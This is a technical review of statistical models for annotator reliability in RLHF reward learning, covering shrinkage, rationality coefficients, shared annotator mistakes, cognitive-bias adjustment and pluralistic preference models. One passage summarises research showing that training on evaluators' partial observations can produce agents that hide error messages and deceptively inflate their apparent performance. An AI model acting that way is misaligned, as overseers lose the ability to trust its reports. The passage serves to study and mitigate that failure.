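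For 1,394 people with at least six ratings each, the typical error in predicting held-out ratings was 25.5 points with one line for everyone, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with shrinkage. Most of the improvement came from treating people separately. Shrinkage mattered more when data were scarce, since it beat the shared line from five ratings per person onwards, whereas separate lines needed 20 to match it. With about three ratings, shrinkage did worse than the shared line. It also made predictions worse for 28% of people, because it pulls estimates too close to the average for people who really are unusual.

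This is good evidence for partial pooling in general but only indirect evidence for pooling annotator accuracies. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%, and the full method reduced it by 8.6%. A personal offset cancels when the same person compares two answers, so most of the full method's gain would not carry over to pairwise labels. Shrinkage left the share of pairs ranked correctly at 68.3%, because it cannot change the rankings when everyone's slope is positive. The average log-loss on held-out comparisons improved by 5.7%, but the median change was close to zero.

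On MultiPref, where the answers are ordered categories instead of scores out of 100, Raj found an improvement of only 0.5%, although a formula based on Gaussian variation had predicted 18%. Raj concludes that such data would need a different model and suggests one option, the beta-binomial, which BetaPRM uses for its success counts.

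## Errors that a single accuracy figure does not describe

The likelihood with a single accuracy η assumes that an annotator is equally likely to err on every comparison and errs independently of other annotators. It also assumes that every comparison has a correct label. In practice, people make more mistakes on hard comparisons, and their mistakes are correlated. They also want different things and sometimes have no settled preference.

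### Hard questions

Hosseini and colleagues estimate a rationality coefficient α for each expert, and in their model the chance of an error depends on the question. The table gives the probability that a label favours the option with the lower reward, under this model and under a constant flip rate. With α = 0.7, the two models agree at a reward difference of 2.

| Reward difference | Plain Bradley–Terry | Constant flip rate, η = 0.9 | Rationality coefficient, α = 0.7 |
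|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The models differ mainly on obvious pairs, because the label on a close pair is already nearly random and flipping it changes little. An annotator's mistakes on obvious pairs are therefore the best evidence of which model fits.

Golden questions are usually obvious pairs, so if the rationality model is right, a constant-rate model fitted to them can underestimate errors on closer pairs. The annotator with α = 0.7 gets 97% of questions right at a difference of 5. The constant-rate model matches that score with an η of about 0.98, but it then predicts 14% wrong labels at a difference of 2, when the true figure is 20%.

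The idea of combining labeler ability with item difficulty comes from classification. *OpinionRank* (2021) credits Whitehill and colleagues with the first extension of Dawid and Skene's model that includes both. Their method, GLAD, gives each labeler an ability and each item an easiness, and the log-odds of a correct label are the product of the two. The Bradley–Terry model with a rationality coefficient has the same form, with the reward difference as the easiness. GLAD needs several labels on an item to estimate its easiness, whereas a reward model can estimate the reward difference for a pair that nobody has labeled.

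One coefficient per annotator still cannot describe a doctor who judges medical answers well and legal answers badly. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, replace it with a function of the context x, which can describe the annotator, the question or both. A label then has probability σ(s(x)Δ), with

s(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x),

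where ψ₀ and ψ are known features and γ is a vector of learned weights. The first term has no learned weight, which fixes the scale and direction of the rewards.

This flexibility makes the model harder to fit. The loss is convex in the reward parameters when γ is fixed, and in γ when the reward parameters are fixed, but not in both together. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore alternate gradient steps between the two. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values if the starting point is close enough to those values.

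Their experiment with real labels used 42,306 comparisons derived from the ratings of about 1,500 people in the PRISM dataset. x contained only annotator traits, such as age, education and familiarity with language models, so the experiment does not test whether reliability varies with the question. The coefficient was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.01 higher for fluent English speakers. All three confidence intervals exclude zero, but they are probably too narrow because the calculation assumes independent comparisons, and each person supplied about 28.

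These coefficients are also doubtful measures of rationality. They measure how closely a group's choices follow one shared reward, so a group with unusual tastes gets a lower coefficient even if its members choose carefully. On the same dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent they were. Both findings could be right if the effects of traits are real but small, or if those effects reflect taste.

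### Shared mistakes

Suppose five annotators label ten pairs of answers, and the reward model gives both answers in each pair the same score. On six pairs, everyone picks the better answer. On the other four, one answer is fluent but false. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 always pick the false answer, and annotators 4 and 5 never do. The table shows the mean accuracies that the alternating updates produce from a Beta(8, 2) prior.

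| | Annotators 1–3 | Annotators 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels out of ten | 6 | 10 |
| Estimate if the answers were known | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Estimate after one round | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Estimate after many rounds | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The reliability estimates for the two groups are swapped. Annotators 1, 2 and 3 outvote the other two in the first round, so each false answer gets a probability of 0.83 of being the better one. Their agreement with each other then raises their estimated reliability, which gives their votes more weight and raises that probability to 0.98 in the second round.

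Better computation would not help, because even an exact calculation makes the majority's answers to the four disputed pairs 476 times as probable as the minority's. The model assumes that errors are independent. Under that assumption, three people would rarely make the same four mistakes, so the model assigns a high probability to their answers.

Annotators seem to share a weakness in judging factual accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, found that people's overall preference scores reflect most types of error fairly well but under-represent factual mistakes.

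*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry model for how well a label should match the annotator's true preference, given gaps in knowledge, limited resources and cognitive biases. A label from someone who could not check the facts then changes the rewards less than a label from someone who could. In a setting where annotators were likely to give unreliable labels, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods. This is an improvement, but it does not establish that the rewards match what well-informed annotators would choose.

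Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that adjusting for the difficulty of a question also discounts the people who answered it correctly. They instead set the coefficient separately for each label. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as rating "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". The coefficient is then

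α = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ is the value of D at which the coefficient falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls.

In their main test, the researchers trained a language model on questions designed to provoke 29 biases. They simulated the labels, with a fixed ratio of biased to correct ones. Before training, the model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. The table shows the percentage after training.

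| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed coefficient | Adjusted coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 67.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 53.5 |

A fixed coefficient multiplies every reward difference by the same number, so the biased majority still determines which answer gets the higher reward. When two rewards are equal, the gradient of a label's loss with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude of half the label's coefficient. One correct label therefore outweighs three biased ones only if its coefficient is more than three times theirs.

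The method needs a judge that can recognize the bias. On the 21 biases that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the adjusted coefficient raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with the fixed one. On the four where the judge was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 annotated examples per bias to find the biases on which the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores there. Like golden questions, these examples add information from outside the annotators' labels.

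Horter and colleagues argue that the method tolerates a poor judge. They added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%. Even then, the average benefit to the coefficients when the judge was right exceeded the average damage when it was wrong. But they recalculated the coefficients without retraining the model. With three biased labels for each correct one, a small advantage in the coefficients would not be enough for the correct labels to outweigh the biased ones.

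They also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, since they use a language model to overrule what people explicitly chose. They say they do this only where psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for errors in reasoning about probability, but there are no such experiments for most comparisons of chatbot answers.

Annotators can also share a mistake because they all see the same incomplete record. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models evaluators who judge by what they believe happened. Suppose a failed step lowers the reward by 3, but the agent hides the error message. Evaluators who see no error and put the probability of failure at 0.1 subtract only 0.3. Even careful evaluators then prefer the agent that hides its failures. Lang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, training on such feedback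 is guaranteed to produce policies that deceptively inflate their performance, go to excessive lengths to make a good impression, or both.

If we knew the evaluators' beliefs, we could work back from the 0.3 to the 3. Lang and Forré (2025) develop this approach in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* and analyse when the feedback still leaves the evaluators' values ambiguous. Because a precise model of people's beliefs is hard to obtain, they also define a weaker requirement, belief model covering. They suggest using the internal representations of adapted foundation models to meet it, but describe this proposal as preliminary.

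### Different preferences

An annotator whose tastes differ from the majority's can also get a low accuracy estimate. Suppose ten annotators label the same 20 pairs of answers. In ten pairs, one answer is factually wrong and everyone picks the other. In the other ten pairs, the answers differ only in length, and seven annotators always prefer the shorter answer and three the longer one.

If the method takes the majority's choices as the true preferences, a Beta(8, 2) prior becomes Beta(28, 2), with mean 0.93, for each of the seven people in the majority and Beta(18, 12), with mean 0.60, for each of the three in the minority. The method therefore rates three consistent people only slightly above people who guess. It also applies this low estimate to factual questions, on which the three have made no mistakes. Under the mean-field update, each of their votes on the next factual question has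 a weight of 0.42, compared with 2.89 for a majority member's vote.

If the ten annotators had labelled only the pairs that differ in length, the three would have ended with Beta(8, 12), and their votes for longer answers would have counted as evidence for shorter ones.

Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced, infers a hidden user type instead of an error rate. The type is a vector c, and the reward of an answer depends on both the answer and c. An encoder network reads several comparisons labelled by one person and outputs a distribution q(c). For each label from that person, training maximizes the evidence lower bound

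E_q[log σ(Δ(c))] − KL(q(c) ‖ p(c)),

where Δ(c) is the reward difference for a user of type c and p(c) is the prior. This is amortized inference, so the network can estimate a new user's type from a few labels without retraining. In the example, it could assign the seven and the three to different types, each with its own preference about length, and still learn from all ten that false answers are bad.

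The method needs several labels from each person and a record of who gave them. Comparisons determine the scale of the rewards poorly, so the learned rewards can be much larger for some users than for others, which makes it harder to train one policy for everyone. Poddar and colleagues used a pairwise classification scheme to keep the rewards within bounds. On language datasets with conflicting users, they report a 10% to 25% improvement over existing methods, which came from predicting users' preferences more accurately.

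Poddar and colleagues say they are concerned less with irrational annotators than with rational people who disagree. If annotators are mistaken, variational preference learning can fail in the opposite way to an accuracy estimate, by treating their errors as preferences. The three annotators who chose fluent falsehoods were perfectly consistent, so the method could treat them as a type of user who likes fluent falsehoods, and a policy trained for that type would produce such falsehoods.

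Later methods represent differences between people more simply. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes low-rank reward modelling, which learns a small set of basic reward functions and gives each annotator a weight for each one. Once the basic functions are fixed, a few comparisons are enough to find a new person's weights. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) models a population with a small ensemble of reward models, and proves that such an ensemble can accurately represent diverse preferences. With either approach, it is still hard to tell a consistent taste from a consistent mistake, because both can produce the same labels.

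### No settled preference

An annotator's accuracy has no clear meaning if there is no preference that a label could match. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

In PRISM, the researchers found 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. Of these, 44 were exact repeats of the same prompt and answer. The researchers judged that the content gave no plausible basis for a preference in 25 of the 44, as with the stock reply to "Hello". They attributed another 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

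Wording also affected the ratings. PluriHarms contains three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words, and in 17% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

For their main result, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and measured how consistently each annotator rated each theme. Their inconsistency ratio is

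variance of the annotator's ratings within a theme / average variance of equally many of that annotator's ratings drawn at random.

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes. The half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. The researchers then repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped this majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

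The effect of filtering may be smaller than 18.6%. The paper's appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half of annotators votes, and 11 when only the less consistent half votes. If the 18.6% combines the two counts, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped about 11% of prompts. Removing a random half would also flip some prompts with ratings near 50, and comparing the two results would show how much of the effect is due to inconsistency.

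The ratio may also penalize careful judgement. The self-harm theme can include both a request for instructions and a question from someone who wants to avoid the risks. An annotator who rates both at 90 because of the topic gets a low ratio, while one who rates them 90 and 10 gets a high one. The second annotator also has a lower average rating, which could explain why "inconsistent" annotators seem more permissive even if their preferences are real. The exact repeats in PRISM are better evidence of instability because the item did not change.

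Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that inconsistencies average out over many labels. Random variation does average out, but an effect of wording that pushes most people in the same direction does not. Another objection is that a richer noise model, with parameters for each annotator and each item, could account for the inconsistencies. They agree that such models are available but argue that different causes call for different remedies, such as discarding ratings with no preference behind them and rewriting questions that people interpret in different ways. They also accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning, and they acknowledge that they do not know whether filtering annotators by consistency improves a reward model.

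Huang and colleagues infer a "true" preference for each pair. They say that this preference need not be the one correct answer and that it serves as a statistical estimator combining conflicting labels. This avoids the claim that every comparison has a right answer, but an annotator's reliability score then measures agreement with the combined estimate. It is no longer obvious why people who agree with that estimate more often should have more influence over it.

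Asking an annotator the same question twice can help separate carelessness from other causes of disagreement. If an annotator labels clear pairs with accuracy η and errs independently each time, two labels on the same pair agree with probability η² + (1−η)², which is 0.82 for η = 0.9 and 0.52 for η = 0.6. The three people who prefer long answers have an estimated accuracy of 0.60, but they would agree with themselves every time, so random error cannot explain their low score. The three who prefer fluent falsehoods would too, so repetition cannot distinguish taste from a shared mistake.

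Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat so that people don't answer from memory. Estimating one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000.

### Evidence or authority

Whether to give less weight to people who disagree depends on why their judgement matters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators.

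In the first, extension, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. The designers' answers are correct by definition, so golden questions they write directly measure an annotator's accuracy.

In the second, annotators provide evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as whether an answer is true, it makes sense to estimate each annotator's accuracy and give experts more weight. If it concerns what a community thinks, the goal is to estimate the share of people who hold each view. Disagreement is then part of what is measured, and Coyne argues that scores for agreement between annotators are inappropriate.

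In the third, annotators have authority as a representative sample of the public, somewhat like a small legislature. Their choices count because of whom they represent, whether or not those choices match an independent truth. Weighting annotators by estimated accuracy would be like giving extra votes to legislators who usually side with the majority. Coyne adds that a lone annotator has no such authority, because it requires a random or representative group and probably also the developer's consent to be bound by the group's decisions.

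If the harm ratings in PluriHarms are evidence of how dangerous a prompt is, removing unreliable raters may be justified, although a consistent rater can still be wrong. If the raters instead represent the public, removing the more permissive half replaces the public's standard with a stricter one.

Liu, Shi and Sun frame the same issue as a statistical question. Before fitting a richer model, one has to decide whether to estimate an average preference, the preference of a subgroup or individual, or a robust compromise.

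Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. In the example with ten annotators, estimating accuracies from the factual pairs alone would give everyone a Beta(18, 2) distribution with a mean of 0.90, and the 7–3 split on length would remain as a record of what people want. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which questions have a correct answer. A comparison between a long, accurate answer and a short one with a small mistake involves both dimensions, so the annotator would have to judge accuracy and length separately.
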